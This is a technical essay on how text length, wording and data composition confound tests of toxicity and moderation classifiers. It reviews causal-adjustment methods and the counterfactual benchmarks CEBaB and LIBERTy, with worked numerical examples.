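Many platforms and researchers now use language models to judge comments, so results from convolutional networks and logistic regressions may no longer apply. Several recent studies include length, but most leave its separate effect unclear.

Google researchers found that PaLM 2, an older language model, was less accurate at judging longer comments (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024, *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*). Trained raters had already checked the comments against Google's rules. Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, so "longer" often means a few sentences. The researchers suggest that the model may overlook a short abusive passage in an otherwise innocent comment. But the long and short comments were different comments, and the long ones may simply have been harder to judge. Lower accuracy also doesn't show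 whether scores went up or down, since both missed abuse and false alarms reduce it.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, had more control over their texts because they assembled inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from randomly chosen harmful and harmless sentences. They asked three fairly small language models, versions of Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, to list the harmful sentences by number. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences in longer inputs. When Llama-3 judged sentences from a Jigsaw dataset one at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic ones, although most of the sentences it flagged were harmless.

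Even in this experiment, length could not vary alone, because lengthening the input must change either the number of harmful sentences or their share of the total. At about 30 tokens per sentence, an input of 600 tokens contains 20 sentences and one of 6,000 contains 200. If a quarter are harmful, the model has to find 5 in the short input and 50 in the long one. If both inputs contain 10 harmful sentences, their share falls from 50% to 5%. The researchers tried both designs. The second is closer to an insult inside a long comment, but it tests dilution (more harmless text around the same abuse) as much as length.

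The position of the abuse also matters, but the findings conflict. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models generally detected harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests guard models, language models trained to check what people ask a chatbot and how it answers. When the researchers moved the decisive passage towards the beginning and added harmless filler, several guard models became much less accurate, while the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, stayed close to its best performance. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results suggest that the effect of additional text depends on where it goes.

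*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), another recent study, examines a model that scores how harmful a chatbot's answers are. Among 998 refusals of 6 to 95 words, longer ones tended to get slightly higher harmfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.208. A linear relationship with length accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores, and 96.3% of the refusals got the safest possible score. The study did not vary length independently of content, so longer refusals may have scored worse because of what they added.

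Length can also appear to matter when a model is reacting to a particular word. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compare human ratings of 1.25 million Civil Comments posts with the judgments of Claude Haiku 5.5, a current language model. Among comments the human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12.1% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your" and 50.9% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 5.9% and 10.0% of these groups, respectively.

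Longer comments have more room for "you", so length is a confound, but the pattern appeared within each of five bands of comment length. Yue and Vance also changed "you" to "they" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a discussion, and Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Length can't explain that drop, because swapping one pronoun for another barely changes the word count. Someone who compared only long and short harmless comments might well have found that Haiku flags the long ones more often and blamed their length. That result would be the opposite of the complaint about early Perspective, so users can't assume that a new classifier will react to length in the same direction as an old one.

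No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how a comment's length alone affects its score from a commercial moderation service. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of several such services, mentions that OpenAI recommends submitting text in chunks of 2,000 characters for the best performance, but it gives no measurements of how scores differ for shorter or longer texts.

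## When is a concept-level test valid?

A moderator can use a concept-level test to learn how a classifier will treat the comments on their forum before deciding whether to install it. But the test may not identify which property of the comments changes the score, which a developer needs to know to repair the classifier.

On a forum where anti-Semitic comments are mostly short and anti-Asian comments mostly long, the length-only model really will score the anti-Semitic ones 0.24 higher on average. The concept-level test predicts this correctly, although the model ignores which group a comment attacks. Suresh and colleagues defend concept-level tests for this reason. If the data have the same mix and correlations as the context in question, the test shows which correlations the model would use there.

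The moderator's question has a simple formula. Let $D$ be the deployment distribution, the mix of texts the model will meet in use, and let $a$ and $b$ be the two concepts. The moderator wants to know

$$\Delta_D = \mathbb{E}_D[f(x) \mid a] - \mathbb{E}_D[f(x) \mid b]$$

which is the average score of the comments on that forum that express $a$, minus the average for those that express $b$. Nothing in the formula refers to causes. A concept-level test estimates it well if each example set resembles a random sample of the forum's comments on that concept. Users rarely sample at random, so they have to check whether the resemblance holds.

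### Comments from the right place

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much the source of the texts can matter. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from all those posted on September 21, 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. They compared hate-speech classifiers by average precision, which summarises how well a classifier ranks hateful texts above the rest. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck (a suite of tests for known difficulties), 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

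Part of this drop comes from how rare hate speech is. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports that it makes up 31% of English academic datasets and 0.16% of Nigerian tweets. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of hateful texts and 5% of harmless ones in both sources. Among 10,000 texts from the academic datasets, it would flag 2,790 hateful and 345 harmless texts, so 89% of its flags would be correct. Among 10,000 Nigerian tweets, it would flag about 14 hateful and 499 harmless ones, so only 3% would be correct.

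A concept-level shift avoids this problem because it averages the scores within each set, so what matters is the makeup of the concept on the site, not how common it is. Political hate made up 66% of the hate speech in the German tweets and none of it in the Arabic ones. In India, 41% was religious, mostly against Muslims, while the Kenyan sample contained no religious hate. A set of "hateful comments" from German Twitter would therefore poorly represent those on an Indian forum. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to a mismatch between the groups that academic datasets emphasise and the groups that people actually attack.

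Even comments from the right forum can come in the wrong proportions. The researchers chose to make a third of each Kaleidoscope dataset comments that moderators had removed, which may not match the share on the forum. For example, if a set had 200 removed and 100 surviving political comments, and the classifier flagged 60% of the removed ones and 10% of the others, it would flag 130 of the 300, or 43%. If the dataset had ten times too many removed comments relative to surviving ones, the forum would have only 20 removed comments for every 100 surviving ones, and the classifier would flag 22 of those 120, or 18%.

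### When the correlations change

Suppose the operator of a second forum reads the test result from the first and expects the same bias. On the second forum, half the comments about each group are short and half are long. The length-only model now averages 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50 for both groups, so the shift disappears. The three invented models from earlier compare as follows:

| Invented model | Shift on the first forum | Shift on the second forum |
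|---|---|---|
| Length-only | 0.24 | 0 |
| Content-only | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mixed | 0.14 | −0.10 |

The first forum's test result was correct for that forum. The second operator can't use it to predict what will happen on the second forum, because the length-only and content-only models produced the same result on the first forum but behave differently on the second. On the second forum, the shift happens to equal the causal effect of content, since length no longer differs between the groups.

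Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, produced a similar failure with a real model. They trained the language model BERT to predict whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful. They adjusted how many votes a review needed to count as helpful so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones in the training data were labeled helpful. The model learned to use a review's sentiment as a clue. On test data where 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones were labeled helpful, its accuracy fell below chance.

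Correlations can also change over time on a single site, for instance when one group starts writing much shorter comments, as conservatives did in Liu and Shu's Reddit data. The results of a test on old comments may therefore no longer apply to the site.

### Reweighting the old comments

If the mix of texts has changed in a known way, a user can sometimes correct for it without labelling a new collection. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Mandoline*, describe a method for estimating a model's accuracy on a new site from labelled texts from an old site and unlabelled texts from the new one. The user writes slicing functions, small programs that each answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it contains the word "not". Mandoline then compares how common each combination of answers is in the two collections and gives every old text a weight:

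$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(g(x))}{p_{\text{old}}(g(x))}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of answers for text $x$. Mandoline gives more weight to old texts of a kind that is more common on the new site, and uses the weighted average over the old texts to estimate the average on the new site. With many slices, some combinations are too rare to count reliably, so Mandoline fits a statistical model of the slices. The user can also state how often each slicing function is wrong.

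The same weights can correct a concept-level test. Among the 200 comments from the first forum, 40% are short and anti-Semitic, compared with 25% on the second forum, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. Long anti-Semitic comments rise from 10% to 25% and get a weight of 2.5. The weighted average for the length-only model is then

$$\frac{80 \times 0.625 \times 0.7 + 20 \times 2.5 \times 0.3}{80 \times 0.625 + 20 \times 2.5} = 0.50$$

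The anti-Asian comments also average 0.50, so the method correctly predicts that the shift will disappear.

This works only because the slices record both the length and the target of each comment. Overall, each forum has equal numbers of short and long comments, so a user who sliced only by length would give every comment a weight of 1 and wrongly predict a shift of 0.24. If the first forum had no long anti-Semitic comments, reweighting couldn't be used to estimate how the model would score them. The method also assumes that the same text would deserve the same label on both forums, which isn't always true when their rules differ.

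Chen and colleagues tested Mandoline on Civil Comments after changing how often the comments mentioned each of eight identities. The unadjusted estimate of a toxicity classifier's accuracy was off by 1.62 percentage points, while Mandoline's was off by 0.12. Simple keyword searches for the identities worked about as well as human labels. However, an older method, which takes its weights from a second classifier trained to tell old texts from new ones, was off by only 0.03.

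The slices matter more when the change is larger. In another experiment, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the new collection contained many more pairs with overlapping words. With slices for word overlap alone, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding three more kinds of slice reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the older method's output as a slice reduced it to 0.6. The researchers could measure these errors because they had labels for the new collection. A user without labels could not tell whether an estimate was off by 17 points or by less than one.

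### Does the set represent the concept or the search?

In the comparison of tools on r/funny, the classifier missed 99% and 86% of the template sentences about politics, 80% of the comments from the keyword filter, and 66% of the comments Kaleidoscope retrieved. These figures partly reflect how each tool collected its texts.

The template sentences mostly had the form "*politician* is a *adjective* *noun*" or "*group* has *adjective* views on *issue*". Thousands of them give a precise failure rate for one way of writing about politics, but they contain little of the variety of a real forum. The keyword filter found real comments but also irrelevant ones, such as a remark that the writer must have missed Donald Trump's cameo in something. When the classifier didn't flag an irrelevant comment, the test counted that as an error. If 25 of the 124 comments were irrelevant and the classifier flagged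 none of them, its failure rate on the political ones would be 75%, not 80%. The filter also missed political comments that didn't name a politician on its list. The similarity search found phrases that Suresh and colleagues had not thought of, such as "gun-owning republican".

They conclude that the classifier is more likely to flag political comments as they actually occur on the forum. But some of their choices could also have lowered the failure rate of the retrieved set. They first searched for "Trump", which returned clusters of long discussions about race, comments on the election, and short, aggressive insults, and they picked which comments to start from. They also set up a separate collection for "detailed political issue discussions". If the calm comments went there, the remaining ones would have been easier for a toxicity classifier to catch.

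The difference between 80% and 66% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But 66% may not be the right figure for r/funny, because nobody checked any of the sets against a random sample of the forum's political comments.

Keyword searches have the same problem in hate-speech research generally. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains that searching for a list of hateful words returns harmless posts that contain them and misses hateful posts that don't. Similarity search depends less on exact words, but it tends to return whatever is common on the forum. One participant in Kaleidoscope's user study wanted positive discussions of LGBT people from r/funny and kept getting negative ones. Participants also tended to add whole clusters after only skimming them.

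A random sample would avoid these distortions but require much more reading. Hateful tweets made up 0.7% of the HateDay data on average, so a user would have to read about 27,000 random tweets to find 187 hateful ones, the size of the set of insults against moderators. A quicker check is to label a smaller random sample and see whether the few relevant comments in it resemble the retrieved set in length, tone and average score.

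### Is length a confound or part of the concept?

Calling length a confound assumes it is separate from the concept. If anti-Semitic comments on a forum are typically short, someone could object that brevity is how anti-Semitism appears there, and that removing it would leave an artificial concept. Social scientists have a similar dispute about race and sex.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should treat race as a collection of elements that they can study separately, not as one unchangeable trait. They propose either exposing people to a racial cue and measuring the response, or comparing members of the same group who differ in an element that can change. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, list surnames that could serve as cues, since about 90% of people called Washington are Black and 98% of people called Yoder are white.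 They also point to findings that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnic category in Haiti, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala. If anti-Semitic comments are also a bundle of elements, length is one of them, and it makes sense to ask how much length contributes by itself.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that social categories can be separated so cleanly from their features. They argue that some features are part of what makes a category what it is, rather than causes or effects of it. Their main example is Catholicism, which consists partly of things like believing in the resurrection and attending Sunday Mass. A researcher who holds these constant to find the effect of "being Catholic" alone is no longer studying Catholicism as it exists. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to removing a hydrogen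 atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion with different properties.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. This gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into, and it vanished within departments. A standard causal analysis treats the choice of department as a separate step between sex and admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that associating some subjects with men is part of what sex means in society, so an analyst can't hold it fixed and assume that the category stays the same.

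The objection applies to some properties of comments more than others. A conspiracy theory about Jewish bankers is part of what makes a comment anti-Semitic. If researchers compared only anti-Semitic and anti-Asian comments that used the same stereotypes, they would discard much of what distinguishes the two kinds of attack. Length is reasonably a confound when the question is about content, because a comment of eight words can be as anti-Semitic as one of two hundred. But in the set of insults against moderators, brevity was part of the concept, because the user chose it on purpose.

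The moderator doesn't need to decide whether properties such as length belong to the concept. A valid concept-level test can support the claim that "anti-Semitic comments, as people write them on this forum, score higher", which covers all the properties of those comments, including length. One Kaleidoscope user reasoned this way about homophobic and transphobic comments, and worried about the difference between the two sets even though swapping the group's name had little effect. To claim that "the model scores them higher because they are anti-Semitic", a user has to say which properties belong to the concept, preferably before seeing the scores.

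### What an invariant model looks like in real data

It is tempting to expect that a model which ignores a property will give the same average score to texts with and without it. Veitch and colleagues show that this depends on how the texts and their labels came about. They call a model counterfactually invariant to a property $Z$ if changing $Z$, along with everything in the text that depends on it, never changes the prediction. If $X(z)$ is the text that would exist had the property been $z$, the definition is

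$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Researchers usually can't observe both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what an invariant model's scores should look like in ordinary data.

In some data, the label comes first and shapes the text. For example, a film critic decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. Suppose a model ignores genre and gives every positive review 0.9 and every negative review 0.1. If 70% of the comedy reviews are positive but only 40% of the horror reviews are, comedy averages 0.66 and horror 0.42. This shift of 0.24 makes an invariant model look biased, but it disappears when the user compares reviews with the same label. In this kind of data, an invariant model's scores are independent of the property among texts with the same label, written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, where $Y$ is the label.

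In other data, the text comes first and people label it after reading it, as when shoppers vote on whether a review was helpful. Now the comparison within labels can mislead. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to clothing reviews that mention sizes and 0.2 to those that don't, and half the positive and half the negative reviews mention sizes. Both groups average 0.50, as they should. But suppose also that products with happy customers attract generous voters, so that positive reviews get more helpful votes:

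| Review | Helpful share, with sizes | Helpful share, without sizes | Average score of the helpful reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 60% | 0.56 |
| Negative | 60% | 20% | 0.65 |

Negative reviews are more likely to need information about sizes to win a helpful vote, so among helpful reviews, the negative ones contain it more often than the positive ones. Someone who looked only at helpful reviews would see a difference of 0.09 and wrongly conclude that the model reacts to sentiment. When the property and the label share a cause like this, the right pattern to test for is equal scores overall, $f(X) \perp Z$. If the link comes instead from how someone selected the data, and the property has no real bearing on the label, the right comparison is again within labels.

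Moderators read a comment before they remove it, so the text shapes the label. In a dataset for which annotators wrote hateful sentences to order, the label shaped the text. Veitch and colleagues trained models with a penalty for departing from the pattern expected in one kind of data or the other, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in product reviews. On data where the label shaped the text, the penalty for the wrong pattern made the models more sensitive to the swap than no penalty did.

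Even a test for the right pattern would flag the length-only model as biased. Changing the group that a comment attacks needn't change its length, so the model can be perfectly invariant to the group and still produce a shift of 0.24. The theorem assumes that the parts of the text that don't depend on the property are also uncorrelated with it in the data. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their work.

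A model can show the right pattern without being invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that such patterns place no limit on how often a yes-or-no prediction would change if the concept were changed. Suppose a classifier flags half the anti-Semitic comments and half the anti-Asian ones. Replacing the group in each comment might change none of the decisions, or it might reverse every one. The flag rates would be the same in either case, so the only way to find out is to score both versions of the same comment.

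## Can statistical adjustment separate the causes?

Scoring both versions of a comment requires someone to write the second version. Statistical adjustment tries to avoid this by using only the two sets of real comments. The user records other properties in which the sets differ, then compares comments that are alike in those properties. The four common ways to do this all give the right answer on the invented length example.

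### Four ways to adjust for length

Stratification sorts the comments into groups, or strata, and compares the two sets within each group. In the invented example, most anti-Semitic comments were short and most anti-Asian ones long. Comparing short comments only with short ones, and long with long, gives these differences:

| Invented model | Raw shift | Difference among short comments | Difference among long comments |
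|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only | 0.24 | 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 |
| Content-only | 0.24 | 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 | 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 |
| Mixed | 0.14 | 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 |

Each difference equals the causal effect of the content. To get a single number, the user averages over the strata:

$$\Delta_{\text{adj}} = \sum_z P(z)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a, z] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid b, z]\bigr)$$

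Here $z$ is a stratum, $P(z)$ is its share of all the comments, and $a$ and $b$ are the two concepts. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of studies that use text to remove confounding, gives the general form of this formula, called backdoor adjustment. The formula assumes that comments in the same stratum don't differ in anything else that affects the score. Wide strata can break this assumption. For example, in a band of 1 to 20 words, the anti-Semitic comments might average 6 words and the anti-Asian ones 15. Narrower bands reduce the problem but contain fewer comments.

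In matching, the user pairs each anti-Semitic comment with an anti-Asian one of the same length and averages the differences in score. The example has 80 short anti-Semitic comments but only 20 short anti-Asian ones, so the user must either use each short anti-Asian comment four times or drop 60 of the short anti-Semitic ones. This choice doesn't change the result for the three models in the table, but it does for the earlier model that gave a high score only to comments that were both short and anti-Semitic. Reusing comments keeps the original mix of short and long anti-Semitic comments and gives an effect of 0.40. Dropping comments leaves 20 short pairs and 20 long ones and gives an effect of 0.25. When there are many properties to match, the user usually picks the most similar comment by some measure, such as the distance between embeddings, and assumes that the measure reflects everything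 relevant.

Regression fits an equation to all the scores at once. With the linear equation from earlier, $f(x) = \alpha + \beta\,c(x) + \gamma\,\ell(x)$, the fitted value of $\beta$ is the estimated effect of the content. Regression can handle exact word counts and many properties at a time, but it assumes that the equation has the right form.

Weighting uses the propensity score $e(z)$, the probability that a comment with properties $z$ belongs to the first set. Comments in the first set are weighted by $1/e(z)$ and those in the second by $1/(1-e(z))$. In the example, 80% of the short comments are anti-Semitic. Each short anti-Semitic comment counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each short anti-Asian one 1/0.2 = 5 times, so both groups of short comments have a total weight of 100. The two groups of long comments also total 100 each. The length-only model then averages 0.50 on both sets, so the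 shift disappears.

Weighting assumes that the propensity scores are right. *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (2018) describes the usual routine. Researchers fit a model that predicts which set a text belongs to, check whether its scores balance the properties across the two sets, and revise the model if they don't. They estimate the effect only after these steps.

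*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) explains two assumptions that all four methods also share. The first, unconfoundedness, is that the user has recorded enough to account for every confound. The second, overlap, is that both kinds of comment occur at every combination of the recorded properties.

### When nothing comparable exists

Suppose all the anti-Semitic comments are short and all the anti-Asian ones are long. Stratification and matching then fail because the two sets have no comments of the same length to compare, and weighting would require dividing by zero. Regression is more dangerous because it still produces a number. Suppose the length-only model gives 0.7 to every comment under 20 words and 0.3 to every longer one. Within each set, the score is the same at every length. The regression therefore estimates that length has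 no effect and attributes the whole difference of 0.40 to content, even though content has no effect on this model's scores.

A nearly empty group is also a problem. If only 1 of 100 long comments is anti-Semitic, that comment gets a weight of 100, and its score can dominate the result. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) describes one remedy, trimming, which drops texts from regions where the groups don't overlap. The result then applies only to the remaining texts. Another remedy is to cap the propensity scores. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) keeps them between 0.1 and 0.9, so no weight exceeds 10, but a cap can leave some of the imbalance.

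Overlap becomes harder to achieve with every property the user adds. Twenty yes-or-no properties have over a million possible combinations, so with two sets of a hundred comments, hardly any comment would match one in the other set on all twenty. The entire text must contain every confound a classifier could react to, but adjusting for all of it, for example through its embedding, leaves no overlap because the text also reveals the property under study. In Gui and Veitch's example of polite and rude emails, anyone who knows the full text of an email knows whether it is polite, so the propensity score is always 0 or 1.

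Neubrander and colleagues show how quickly this destroys overlap. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate with which any classifier could tell the two sets apart from their embeddings. For any margin $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5,

$$\Pr\bigl(\alpha \le e(x) \le 1-\alpha\bigr) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

Even the best classifier must be wrong at least a share $\alpha$ of the time on texts with propensity scores between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If it is rarely wrong overall, such texts must be rare. For example, if a classifier can use the embeddings to tell anti-Semitic from anti-Asian comments with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the comments have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9.

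Erasing everything in the embedding that distinguishes the sets would also erase information about the confounds, which the adjustment needs. In the invented example, this would include length, because length predicts the target of a comment. Neubrander and colleagues instead remove the words that define the property before computing the representation. If the property is positive sentiment, they might remove "loved" and "hated" from reviews but keep "book" and "movie". They prove that removing the words preserves overlap if the remaining text reveals the property only through the confounds. In their simulations, removing the words also reduced bias compared with adjusting for the full text.

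Deleting words works for properties that depend on a known list of words. But deleting "Jewish" from a comment about a banking conspiracy still leaves its target obvious.

Gui and Veitch use a model to predict each text's outcome with and without the property, then adjust for these two predictions instead of the words. This discards information that predicts the property but not the outcome. A later paper, *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), adds that adjusting for irrelevant words reduces overlap and makes estimates less precise.

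### Missing, wrong and unwanted adjustments

No formula can adjust for an unrecorded property, but Cinelli and Hazlett's rule shows how strong such a property would have to be to explain the difference that remains after adjustment.

Properties that people or classifiers recorded with errors are almost as troublesome. Recording sarcasm or hostility, for example, requires judgment. Suppose the confound in the length-only example were tone, with hostile comments replacing short ones and calm comments replacing long ones. Stratifying by true tone would reduce the shift of 0.24 to zero. If a classifier mislabels 10% of the comments, stratifying by its labels leaves a shift of 0.11. If it mislabels 20%, a shift of 0.18 remains, so the adjustment removes only about a quarter of it.

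Errors in labeling the concept itself usually have the opposite effect. In the content-only example, if 10% of the comments in each set belong in the other set at both lengths, the difference shrinks from 0.24 to 0.19.

A user can also adjust for too much. A model might give a score of 0.9 to comments that contain a conspiracy theory and 0.3 to all others. If 60% of the anti-Semitic comments and 20% of the anti-Asian ones contain such a theory, the average scores are 0.66 and 0.42. Stratifying by whether a comment contains a conspiracy theory reduces this shift of 0.24 to zero. That result is correct if the user wants to know whether the model reacts to the name of the group, but it is misleading if the user counts the theories as part of anti-Semitism.

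### Checking the estimates against edited reviews

Testing how far adjustment can be trusted requires cases where the effect is known. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) provides such cases, based on 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. The researchers asked crowdworkers to change what a review said about one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave everything else alone. For example, a crowdworker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep the praise for the decor and the complaint about the waiter. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated each whole review from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

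The researchers then fine-tuned the language model BERT to predict the star rating and measured how its predictions changed with the edits. Changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted ratings by 1.90 stars on average and the human ratings by 1.84. Changing the service raised the predicted ratings by 1.42 stars but the human ratings by only 0.98.

Abraham and colleagues compared methods that had to estimate these effects without seeing the edited review. BERT gives each of the five ratings a probability, so an effect is a list of five changes in probability. If $x'$ is the edited version of review $x$, and $M(x)$ is a method's estimate of the effect, the method's error over a set $D$ of such pairs is

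$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \text{Dist}\bigl(f(x') - f(x),\; M(x)\bigr)$$

The researchers measured the distance between the two effects in three ways. Cosine distance compares only their directions, a second measure compares only their sizes, and Euclidean distance reflects both. An effect that moves all the probability from one rating to another has a size of 1.41.

The simplest method is to use the concept-level shift itself, such as the difference in BERT's output between reviews with good food and reviews with bad food. For matching, the researchers picked a different review that had the desired label for the edited aspect and the same labels for the other three. For regression, they fitted a model to predict BERT's output from the four labels. For both matching and regression, another model had to predict the labels from the text, as it would in ordinary use.

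The CEBaB paper also tested CausaLM, which Feder and colleagues had developed to avoid writing counterfactual texts. CausaLM trains a second copy of the language model to discard one concept, such as the mention of a politician, while retaining others that correlate with it, such as the choice of adjectives. The estimated effect is the difference between the two copies' predictions. CausaLM can simulate removing a concept but not replacing it, so its estimate is the same whether the food in a review changes from bad to good or is no longer mentioned. This put it at a disadvantage on the CEBaB benchmark.

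Causal proxy models are a later alternative. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second model to reproduce the original model's predictions on real reviews. It also learned to predict what the original would do with a changed review, given only the unchanged one and a marker for the change. As training examples of changed reviews, they used either the crowdworkers' edits or real reviews matched on the other aspects. For the five-star BERT model, the errors were:

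| Method | Direction and size | Direction only | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Difference between two sets | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Matching on predicted labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Regression on predicted labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Proxy model trained on matched reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy model trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

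Adjustment was better than the raw difference, but matching gained almost nothing on the combined measure. When BERT only had to tell good reviews from bad ones, matching did far better, with a combined error of 0.19 compared with 0.51 for the raw difference. Abraham and colleagues were struck that such a simple baseline beat most of the more elaborate methods.

The benchmark measures errors in estimating the effect on each individual review. A user wants the average effect from a concept-level test, and these errors don't show how well adjustment estimates that. The raw difference is the same for every review, so it would have some error even if it equalled the true average. Matching compares each review with one that a different person wrote about a different meal, which adds noise, but much of that noise could cancel out over hundreds of pairs. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models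 Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) found that averaging over several matches greatly improved the estimates.

The proxy models have the lowest errors, but the better one needs thousands of edited texts for training, and a user who has those texts can measure the average effect directly. That model may also have learned how crowdworkers tend to edit, since its training and test edits came from the same project.

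The edits are not perfect counterfactuals either. In one, a crowdworker changed "this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "this is an extremely loud restaurant". This added noise but also removed the mention of a hotel, and the majority rating fell from three stars to one. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and most of these pairs received ratings within one star of each other. That is fairly consistent, but one star is more than the average effect of noise on the human ratings, which was 0.72 stars.

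### Texts from a written-down causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with a process they fully controlled. They wrote a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each property depends on others and on random noise. GPT-4o then turned the resulting properties into text. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers changed one property, recalculated everything that depends on it with the same noise, and had GPT-4o write the text again.

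One of their three datasets consists of invented interviews between nurses and a human resources department. A model must predict from the interview whether the nurse has experienced violence at work. The equation for the nurse's department is

$$D = \min\bigl(3, \max(0, \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon))\bigr)$$

Here $G$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, $R$ is a number from 0 to 3 for race, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The department can be family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatric care (2) or the emergency department (3). For an African American man ($R = 0$) and noise of 0.7, the sum is 1.6, which rounds to psychiatric care. If the researchers change the nurse's gender but keep the same noise, the sum falls to 1.1 and the nurse moves to intensive care. One published pair of interviews shows this change. The measured effect of gender therefore includes the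 effect of the new department.

GPT-4o's randomness was turned off, so it would have written much the same interview every time. To vary the texts, the researchers also gave it a randomly chosen conversation template and a persona with a few personal facts, and they kept both the same in the counterfactual. The second dataset contains posts in which people describe their symptoms, and the task is to identify the disease. Its templates are based on real Reddit posts. The third contains personal statements from job applicants, which a model must rate. Texts average 311 to 351 words, and the three datasets together have 3,247 pairs.

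Toker and colleagues tested five models. They fine-tuned three fairly small ones (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the generated texts and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. They compared eight methods of estimating the effects. Five were forms of matching that averaged over the three best matches and differed in how they measured similarity. Another used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite the text, and LEACE removed linear traces of a concept from the model's internal representation. ConceptSHAP only ranks concepts across a whole dataset. They did not test regression or weighting.

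The error in the next table is the mean of the three distances used in CEBaB. The order column gives the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identified which of two changes would raise a given output more.

| Method | Average error | Correct order | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, embeddings fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 74% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching, predicted probabilities of concepts | 0.44 | 69% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
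| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 65% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general DeBERTa embeddings | 0.51 | 64% | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.55 | 49% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 46% | 0.62 | not tested |

The best matching method used embeddings from a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the same label as the tested models. Toker and colleagues suggest that this training makes the embeddings reflect what matters for the task. But it also makes the matching model very similar to one of the tested models, which probably helps explain why the method's error was only 0.16 for DeBERTa. For GPT-4o, the method was only slightly better than the other forms of matching.

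Matching on concepts means looking for a text with the new gender but the old department, whereas the measured effect includes the change of department. Part of the method's error therefore comes from estimating a different effect, as with the conspiracy theories above.

Rewriting did worse than every form of matching on LIBERTy, although *Faithful Explanations* found the opposite on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues explain that human editors and language models both make small changes to an existing text, so a language model can imitate CEBaB's edits well. LIBERTy's reference texts are instead written anew from equations, which Gemini isn't given. This explanation is convincing, but LIBERTy may favour matching just as CEBaB favours rewriting. GPT-4o produced both its candidate texts and its reference texts using the same equations, so they share a style that Gemini's rewrites may lack. Neither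 benchmark shows which method would be more accurate on forum comments.

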